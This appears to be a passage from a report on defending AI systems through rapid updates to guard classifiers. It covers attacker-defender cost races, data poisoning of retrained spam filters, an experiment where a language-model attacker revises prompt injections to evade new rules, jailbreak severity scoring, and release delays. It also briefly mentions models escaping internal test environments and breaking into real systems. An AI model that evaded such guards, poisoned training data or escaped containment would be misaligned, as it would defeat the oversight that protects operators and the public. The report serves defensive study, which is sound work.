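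Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because good and bad versions of the file alternated and the network kept recovering. Errors first appeared on customers' traffic at 11:28, and the engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Six minutes later, they had restored an old version everywhere and most traffic was flowing again. The repair was quick because the file was on Cloudflare's own servers, while CrowdStrike's file was on its customers' computers. Cloudflare has since changed its systems to fall back on the last working configuration where possible.

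### How much time each safeguard adds

The first safeguard is to replay old attacks and harmless inputs through the new version before release. If each input takes 10 milliseconds, one computer can check a million in under three hours, and ten computers in 17 minutes. This reveals forgetting, and also negative flips if the operator compares the two versions input by input. But it tests only the inputs the operator has stored. For example, rerunning CrowdStrike's 12 test cases would not have revealed the fault.

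In shadow mode, which Cisco uses, the new version runs silently on live traffic, so it is tested on inputs that nobody stored. False positives show up quickly. On a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day, a guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises about 70 false alarms in ten minutes, and one that wrongly flags 0.2% raises about 140. Missed attacks take much longer to measure. If the operator confirms ten attacks a day, a fall in detection from 90% to 80% means one more miss a day, which could easily be chance. A few hours in shadow mode are enough to catch a large rise in false positives, but the operator has to rely mainly on replay to check for missed attacks.

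In a staged rollout, the operator sends the update to a small share of users or devices first, then to more if nothing breaks. CrowdStrike now does this with its detection rules, and waits at each stage to collect data. If an operator sends a corrected guard to 1% of users immediately and widens the rollout to 10% after six hours, 50% after twelve and everyone after eighteen, the average user waits about 14 hours for the correction.

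A small first stage can reveal only large problems. On the same service, 1% of users would send about 25,000 harmless exchanges in six hours. A guard with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 25 of them. If the new version's rate were 0.3%, it would flag about 75, and the operator would notice. At 0.12%, it would flag about 30, and the operator would have no reason to suspect a problem.

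Automatic rollback restores the previous version when crashes or false alarms exceed a set limit. It doesn't delay a good update. However, it brings back the weakness that the update was meant to fix, and it can't help a device that has crashed and can't reconnect.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attack does during it. Suppose one update in 200 would cause $5 million of damage if it went to everyone at once, and a staged rollout would prevent 90% of that. Staging then saves $22,500 per update on average. If the attack costs $1,000 an hour across all users, an average delay of 14 hours costs $14,000, so staging is worth it. If the attack costs $10,000 an hour, the same delay costs $140,000, and the operator should move faster. Even then, trying the update on 1% of users for an hour would cost only about $10,000, and a fault like CrowdStrike's would show up within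 minutes.

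## How attackers respond to updates

After an update, some attackers look for a new variant of their attack that the corrected predictor misses, which Biggio and Roli call evasion. Others plant data to spoil the next correction, which is called poisoning. Faster corrections help against new variants, but checking for planted data slows corrections down.

### The race between variants and corrections

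Whether updates wear attackers down depends largely on what a new working variant costs the attacker (c) and how long the operator takes to notice and correct it (T). If a working variant earns the attacker v per hour, the profit on each variant is

vT − c.

The attacker breaks even when T equals c/v. Suppose a spammer earns $50 an hour (v) while a variant gets through the filter, and each new variant costs $400 (c). Each variant then has to last at least eight hours (T) for the spammer to avoid losing money.

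| Time to correct | Profit if a variant costs $400 | Profit if a variant costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | −$100 | −$1,700 |
| 24 hours | $800 | −$800 |
| 72 hours | $3,200 | $1,600 |

When a variant costs $400 and the operator takes 24 hours to correct it, the spammer makes an $800 profit on each variant and has no reason to stop, so the exchange can go on forever. The updates still limit the damage, since an uncorrected variant would keep making money. The operator could end the exchange by correcting variants within eight hours or by making them cost more than $1,200.

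The balance can shift without either side changing its methods. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that when the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, criminals began trying to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying. The higher price raised v, so attacks that had not been worth the effort became profitable. The model also assumes that attackers want money. Someone who wants to hurt a particular person may keep trying no matter how much money or effort one success takes.

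Facebook's engineers designed their defences around a similar race. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) divides each round into four phases. First the attack runs unnoticed, then the operator notices it and prepares a response, then the response works, and finally the attacker notices and changes the attack. The operator tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

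Speed matters even more when each successful attack makes more attacks possible. Stein and colleagues describe phishers who stole users' passwords and sent more phishing messages from the stolen accounts. Facebook's system detected the attack in the eighth hour. If the volume of such an attack doubles every two hours, stopping it after four hours instead of eight prevents four-fifths of the messages.

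For this reason Stein and colleagues would rather release a rough classifier early than wait for a better one. They prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

### When an update raises the attacker's costs

An update makes the next variant of an attack more expensive if it targets a feature that is expensive for attackers to change. Phishers on Facebook once used predictable subject lines, which filters easily caught. They responded by adding punctuation and images, which cost them almost nothing. Facebook then began checking the network addresses the messages came from, so the phishers had to use proxies or networks of hijacked computers, which cost far more than rewording a message.

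Corrections can also accumulate. The tenth variant of an attack has to get past the nine earlier corrections as well as the original filter, so attackers may gradually run out of easy options. This works only if the predictor retains what it has learned, because attackers can reuse any attack it forgets without any new work. It also fails if attackers can keep switching to entirely new methods.

Attackers can lower their costs. Bursztein describes black-market services that test malicious files against antivirus products, and others that disguise files and guarantee that the disguise works. Customers can also split the cost of a variant. If 100 criminals share one that costs $2,000, each pays $20.

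Operators can make this testing harder by revealing little about each verdict, delaying it, and limiting how often attempts can come from each account or network address. According to Bursztein, such limits are so common that they have created a busy market in stolen accounts and addresses. The limits make each variant more expensive to test, though they don't stop a determined attacker.

Facebook also hid some of its countermeasures from attackers. A suspected phisher could still see their own messages on the site, but the intended victims could not, so the phisher might keep sending a useless variant for hours. Operators of guard classifiers have less opportunity to hide their countermeasures, because a jailbreaker reads the model's answer and can usually tell whether the attempt worked.

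### The CAITLYN experiment

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (August 2026) let an attacker study a defence's corrections and respond to them. Their system protects AI agents against the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. Pattern rules first check each file, search result or web page an agent reads, and a language model checks whatever the rules let through.

When an attack gets past both checks, AI agents write and review a new rule. A program accepts the rule only if it matches every example of the attack and flags no more than one of five harmless samples. Another filter then removes rules that are too broad.

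Without new rules, between 77% and 79.5% of 200 unfamiliar attacks succeeded against three agents. Adding four rules cut this to about 39%, but the improvement varied by kind of attack. Against the agent OpenClaw, three of the nine kinds stopped working, four still succeeded at least 83% of the time, and two had never worked.

Liang and colleagues then showed the four rules to a language model acting as the attacker, and gave it 113 attacks that the system had blocked. The attacker could revise each attack up to five times, and learned only whether the system had blocked each revision. Every revision had to try to steer the agent towards the same target as the original attack.

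In 50 of the 113 attacks, the rules matched the target itself, so no permitted revision could succeed. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 got through. The system used the 38 successful revisions to write one more rule, which caught all of them. False positives on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

For a service that checks 10 million harmless texts a day, this increase in the false-positive rate, from 0.4% to 2%, would mean 200,000 false alarms a day instead of 40,000, though Liang and colleagues describe it as a minor drawback. If each further round added as much, the rate would reach 18% after ten more.

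The false-positive rate might not rise that far. In a separate test, the system learned from nine kinds of attack, one after another, and its false-positive rate stayed at 1.6%. Its detection rate rose from 16% to 30% on attacks it had not learned from. However, no attacker in that test was revising attacks to avoid the new rules.

The experiment covers only one exchange, and the attacker had no chance to respond to the final rule. The system also wrote that rule from the same 38 attacks that Liang and colleagues used to test it. The perfect score therefore shows that the system can repair known failures, but not that it would catch the next set of revisions.

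Some of the experiment's conditions helped the attacker. The attacker could read the rules, which is usually impossible with a hosted predictor. The test also measured only whether revised attacks got past the detector, so it may have counted some that would no longer have misled an agent. But a real attacker could sometimes choose a new target, and so might have been able to revise some of the 50 attacks that the experiment treated as impossible to revise.

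The results suggest that the attacker could produce new variants with little effort. It needed at most five attempts each for 60% of the attacks it managed to change. The defenders ran the rule-writing process 77 times to produce the original four rules, and 59 of those runs produced nothing. One rule can block many attacks, so the defenders' effort may still be worthwhile. But the rules were deliberately narrow, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this made them easy to evade as well as easy to check.

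By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between attempts to write new rules and makes no more than ten attempts a day. These limits stop attackers from running up the owner's computing bill, but CAITLYN could fall behind if attackers introduce more than ten new kinds of attack a day.

### Planting data to spoil the next correction

An operator who learns from attacks has to train on some data that attackers supply, which gives attackers a little influence over the next version. Attackers can also try to corrupt a fixed predictor's training data, but only until its training ends, whereas an adaptive defence gives them another opportunity with every update. They may want the predictor to let their attacks through, or to block so many harmless inputs that the operator switches it off.

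In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the second aim on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation regularly retrained the filter on its incoming email. When planted messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email, enough to make the filter useless.

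The planted messages were spam and were labeled as spam, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack. But the attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set.

Attackers have also tried to corrupt the labels. Webmail providers let users correct the spam filter by marking a message "not spam". In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of these votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote for their own messages. The false votes let the spammers keep sending from the same network addresses for longer. The researchers' detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

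Gmail faced at least four large campaigns of false "not spam" reports between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein describes them as attempts to mislead the filter but does not say whether any succeeded. In 2026, *Rapid Poison* showed that attackers can also poison the Rapid Response approach to correcting guard classifiers.

Users famously corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but Tay differed from a retrained filter in important ways. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Tay soon posted racist messages, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*.

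Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. It deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's tweets but did not disclose the exact flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Users had reportedly produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they wrote. Repeating text requires no learning, so it is unclear how much of the episode was poisoning.

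A spam filter only returns a verdict, so nobody can make it publish their words. If its operator retrains it in separate rounds, planted data has no effect until the next version goes live, which gives the operator time to inspect the data, test the new version and reject it if necessary. Microsoft's chatbot Tay apparently had no such checks between a user's message and its next tweet. An operator who removes these checks to correct a predictor faster takes on some of the same risk.

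### Limiting each account's influence

The simplest protection against false reports is to limit how many training examples any one account can contribute. Bursztein recommends either setting a fixed limit or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user.

Suppose 600,000 honest users send 900,000 reports in a week, and an attacker sends 100 from each of 1,000 hijacked accounts. The attacker supplies 10% of all reports. A limit of five reports per account cuts the attacker's share to about 0.6% and affects very few honest users. To get back to 10%, the attacker would need 20,000 accounts.

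Some attackers have that many. If all 1.1 million accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged had worked together and sent five reports each, their reports would have outnumbered the honest ones in this example by six to one. Operators therefore also need to find accounts that act together. Ramachandran and colleagues did this with a grouping method that was nearly ten times as effective as earlier ones, which were designed to find accounts that send spam. Facebook both limited reporting and tracked the reputation of each user who reported.

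Software can apply these limits automatically with almost no delay. But the limits can slow a correction if only a few people have noticed a new attack, especially if those people have new accounts and little reputation. Bursztein gives no figures for how much poisoning the limits prevent, so the main evidence for them is that a large operator recommends them.

### Testing against trusted data

An operator can also check whether new training data makes the predictor worse on examples that attackers could not have touched. Nelson and colleagues tested each new message separately. They trained a small filter on 20 trusted messages and another on the same messages plus the new one, then compared the two filters' mistakes on 50 other trusted messages. They repeated this with five different samples and rejected the new message if it caused too much harm on average.

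The method caught every message from the broad attack on SpamBayes and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The least harmful attack message caused an average of 6.8 fewer legitimate messages to be classified correctly, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam message, so the two kinds were easy to separate. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as small and preliminary.

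The same method could not identify messages from a targeted attack, which tried to make the filter block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The trusted messages did not include that email, so the damage did not show up.

Testing each message separately takes a lot of computation. If each small filter takes a second to train, testing 10,000 new messages with five samples each takes about 14 hours on one computer, although many computers could share the work. A guard classifier based on a language model can take hours to retrain once, so its operator would have to test examples in large batches or test only the finished version.

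Bursztein recommends testing the finished version before release. It must correctly classify a "golden" set of trusted attacks and ordinary inputs, and the operator runs it in shadow mode beside the old version to compare their verdicts. These checks may add only minutes or hours, because the operator can combine them with the usual tests for forgetting and false positives. But a useful correction also changes verdicts, so someone has to decide whether a large change is a sign of poisoning.

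### Recording where examples came from

Provenance records show where each training example came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. They can reveal that many apparently separate examples have a common origin. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had submitted many samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time, and a comparison of the samples' text showed they were equivalent. A developer who counted each sample as a separate discovery would give that family too much weight in a detector.

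Records also help after an operator discovers poisoning. Suppose one account supplied 40 bad examples, from which software generated 4,000 variants. If the records link each variant to its original, the operator can delete all the bad examples and their variants, then retrain. Otherwise, the operator may have to restore a model from before the attack and lose every correction made since.

Keeping provenance records adds almost no delay to an update, but cleaning up after poisoning requires another round of training. PromptRiskDB lists these records as a possible protection against poisoning but gives no measurements of their effect. The records can't show that an example is safe, since an attacker may have hijacked the trusted account it came from.

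### Human review and the delay it adds

People can examine new examples before the predictor learns from them. In Microsoft's *A bit more on the spam chief interview*, an employee explains that when someone marked a message "not spam" in the web interface of the company's hosted email service, a copy went to the spam team for analysis. Microsoft relied on people more than Yahoo did because, in the employee's opinion, people were more accurate at judging false positives. The post gives no figures to support this.

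Reviewing every example in a set of 5,000 takes 83 hours at one minute each, or a day's work for more than ten people. Reviewing a random sample of 300 takes five hours, and if 1% of the examples are planted, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which would have been difficult with the SpamBayes messages for a reviewer who checked only their labels.

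In CAITLYN, experts must review any rule before one installation shares it with others, and sharing is off by default. Its designers did not test this process against a poisoning campaign, and they acknowledge that a plausible-looking bad rule might pass review.

The delay from reviewing updates can also help attackers who are racing to find new variants. In the earlier example, the spammer lost $100 on each $400 variant when the operator corrected it within six hours. Five hours of review would extend the response time to 11 hours, and the spammer would make a $150 profit on each variant.

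A temporary rule can protect the predictor during the hours of review, just as it can during retraining. CAITLYN's owner can let a rule based on a captured attack take effect as soon as it passes the automated checks. If CAITLYN has only indirect signs of an attack, the new rule runs in shadow mode until it has completed seven days or 50 scans with no false alarms and at least one confirmed detection.

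## When the first successful attack already does the harm

A temporary rule can stop an attack within minutes, but it can't undo the harm already done. The argument for adaptive defence therefore holds only if the harm done before each correction is bearable, which depends largely on how much damage a single successful attack can do.

### Initial harm and later harm

The expected loss from a new attack is

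H + λ × W × h.

The first successful attack does the initial harm, H. The later harm is λWh, where λ is the number of further successful attacks per day, W is the exposure window in days, and h is the average harm from each further success. A faster response shortens W, which reduces the later harm but leaves the initial harm unchanged.

In a hypothetical spam campaign, 2.4 million messages get through each day, and each wastes one cent's worth of its reader's time. In a second example, a thief with a stolen bank account takes $3,000 in the first payment, and the bank's fraud detector then approves 48 more payments a day of $250 each. In a third, a jailbreak makes a chatbot give instructions for a serious attack. The instructions have a 1% chance of leading to $1 billion of damage, an expected harm of $10 million, and one more person obtains them every ten days.

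| Attack | Initial harm | Total loss if the window is 24 hours | Total loss if the window is 6 hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam campaign | $0.01 | $24,000 | $6,000 | 75% |
| Stolen account | $3,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 | 60% |
| Dangerous instructions | $10 million | $11 million | $10.25 million | 7% |

The bank may be able to reverse the first payment and so reduce the initial harm, but nobody can take back instructions that someone has copied. The recipient can also pass them on, so harm may continue after the operator has corrected the predictor, in which case the formula understates the loss.

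Speed still matters if a dangerous jailbreak spreads. If ten people a day obtained the instructions, the harm after the first success would be $100 million if the operator took 24 hours to correct the jailbreak, and $25 million if it took 6. But the first success of each new jailbreak also does harm, so with 20 such jailbreaks a year, the operator should expect $200 million of harm even if it corrects each one immediately afterwards.

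The average also doesn't show that nothing happens in 99 cases out of 100 and that the other case does $1 billion in damage. Barth and colleagues excluded such catastrophic attacks from their argument for reactive security.

### Which misuse a late response can still prevent

Peng and colleagues, who tested how well a guard learns from a few jailbreaks, warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial harm. They expect it to work better if misuse requires a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model, because the operator can then interrupt the misuse before it is complete.

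Peng and colleagues also think it matters whether people use a jailbreak for something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Suppose hobbyists make a chatbot swear on Monday and a criminal adopts their method on Friday. An operator who notices the swearing and corrects the guard by Wednesday prevents the serious harm. But a monitor that looks only for serious misuse would ignore the swearing, and a criminal who discovers the jailbreak alone may go straight to the dangerous request. Peng and colleagues therefore think monitoring is most useful if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

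All this is reasoning about how misuse might happen. RapidResponseBench measures how often attacks succeed, but not how much harm each success would do or how many answers an attacker would need.

The claim about long projects depends on whether the attacker can ask questions in advance. Suppose a project needs 40 answers. If each question arises from work done since the previous answer, and the work takes 60 days in total, the attacker needs a working jailbreak throughout. An attacker who knows all the questions beforehand can ask ten a day, finish in four days, and store the answers. The table shows how many jailbreaks each attacker would need, one after another.

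| Attacker | Each jailbreak lasts 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions as they arise over 60 days | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| Asks 40 questions in advance, ten a day | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Needs only one answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who stores answers weakens the defence because a correction doesn't erase the answers already collected. After a three-day window, the attacker who asks in advance has 30 of the 40 answers, and might get the rest from another company's model or a textbook.

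Asking in advance takes more questions, though, because attackers don't know what will go wrong. Preparing for five possible problems at each of 40 steps would take 200 answers, or 20 days at ten a day. The attacker could ask faster, but a monitor can more easily notice hundreds of related questions in an afternoon. A late response is therefore most useful against projects whose problems the attacker can't foresee. It becomes less useful as models improve, since one long answer may replace 40 short ones.

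Attackers who use a hosted model as an agent are easier to interrupt, because they need access to the model throughout the attack. Blocking the agent partway through a series of break-ins protects the organisations it has not yet reached, but the attacker keeps any passwords already stolen.

### Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks

An operator with several open jailbreaks has to decide which to correct first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

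- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
- **Breadth of capability gain** is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
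- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential can score 0.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the assessment ends. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it.

Assessors might raise the score because one particular answer is dangerous enough by itself, or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. They might also raise it because no near-term fix exists, which is the case when the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and so would take a long time to correct. There is no separate level for the lack of a fix, and assessors decide at their discretion whether to raise the score for it.

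The axes cover most of the loss formula. Capability gain affects how much harm each successful attack does, breadth increases the number of ways to do harm, and the other two axes affect how often attackers succeed. Assessors account for the exposure window only at their discretion. No axis directly covers whether anyone can undo the harm.

Anthropic promises to respond immediately to jailbreaks that are severe enough, and gives the example of one that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. By then the initial harm has happened, and even an immediate response can only limit further harm.

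Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large. Today attackers can find it with any vulnerability scanner, so the same jailbreak has a capability gain of 0 and is rated CJS-0.

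If the imagined jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its provisional level even in 2021. Assessors could then choose to raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as one reason for doing so.

After a correction to the guard the next day, the attacker would still have known about the flaw. But the software's developers could repair the flaw, and the attacker's knowledge would become less useful as more servers installed the repair. The later harm from a software flaw therefore depends on updates to both the guard and the vulnerable software. Instructions for making a weapon don't become less useful through this kind of repair.

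### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because jailbreaks can never be fully eliminated, people need a common scale for discussing their severity so that organisations can set priorities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) provides such a scale for ordinary software flaws, though Anthropic acknowledges that these are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks.

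One objection to the scale is that it compares jailbreaks with existing tools, so a jailbreak's severity can fall because other companies' models have become more dangerous. If every model could help with the same attack, each jailbreak would score 0. Fixing one model prevents little harm if attackers can simply use another, which is a good reason for a company to work on something else first. But a government that wants to know the total danger would learn little from these scores.

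The dispute over Fable 5 in June centred on the same comparison. The bypass would probably have scored at or near 0 for capability gain, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency was more concerned with what a determined attacker might achieve next. Assessors can allow for that by raising a level, but the capability-gain axis measures what Anthropic considered important.

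The scale also adds its scores, whereas the loss formula multiplies the number of successes by the harm of each. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, which reduces this mismatch. If each point meant a tenfold increase, adding 2 points and 3 points would be like multiplying 100 by 1,000. The actual steps are much less exact, so two jailbreaks with the same total may differ considerably in expected harm.

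A more practical complaint is that companies assess their own failures. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to findings from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for them before release, but they dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. In the bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings without seeing the grading criteria.

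Publishing the draft criteria for the CJS scale addresses part of this complaint for cybersecurity. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. But the floor only stops a company from lowering a level after adding up the scores. A company that wants a low level can still give low scores, and people can honestly disagree about how to apply the criteria.

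### Preventing the first success

If the initial harm would be unbearable, the operator has to make a first success unlikely. Suppose attackers make N serious attempts, each with an independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance p of succeeding, at least one success in 10,000 attempts is almost certain. To bring the overall chance down to 1%, the operator could make the guard a thousand times harder to get past, so that p is one in a million, or keep p unchanged and reduce the number of attempts to 10.

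Blocking broadly lowers p. Fable 5's safety margin is one example. Its classifiers also block professional security testing, because a request alone doesn't show whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this broadly until it can better limit access to trustworthy users. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, mainly by moving staff from other teams.

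Restricting access lowers N. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners received an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and used it to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. If each partner gave 100 employees access, 5,000 people could use the model, and their employers would know who they were. But defenders outside the programme have to manage without the model. Vetting also gives little protection if an attacker steals a partner's account.

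Suspending a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, stops everyone from exploiting it, but attackers keep the answers they already have. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't restrict access to the model or suspend it, so the decision to publish them matters more.

### Holding back a model

The most cautious option is to delay release until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's chief executive announced several such delays in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

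The pause applies to new frontier models and to general release, so its wording would let Anthropic offer a new model to vetted partners. The pause has no fixed length. In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't say how good the classifiers must become, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic has kept to the condition when it resumes.

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building the next model, although Johnson's article treats it and the release pause as one decision. Amodei also described a third measure, limiting Anthropic staff's own use of a frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) writes that the release pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. This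 reason is broader than the one in the quoted passage, which names the misuse classifiers.

That reason bears on the sixth premise. Guard classifiers are the part of the system that Anthropic can most easily correct after release, and it already has a routine for doing so. It could have released the new models and improved the classifiers in response to attacks. It waited instead, treating later corrections as an inadequate substitute for a good classifier at launch, at least for models more capable than those it had already released.

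Anthropic has an interest in appearing careful, but Amodei calls the delays to release and internal use costly. Investors did not seem worried, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. The previous month, Amodei had said that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

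OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules.

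Holding back a release keeps outside attackers away from the model, but the developer's own staff and software may still use it. Johnson notes that over the summer, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments, and some broke into real systems. A delay protects the public only until another developer releases an equally capable model without adequate safeguards. The delay is most useful if the developer spends the time improving its classifiers, or defenders spend it repairing the software attackers would target.

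Amodei proposes that the government be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, so that companies don't decide alone. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) criticises much of the essay but supports this power. Lifland expects many serious problems, and thinks disputed judgements are hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. Even so, Lifland prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against the benefits of their own products.
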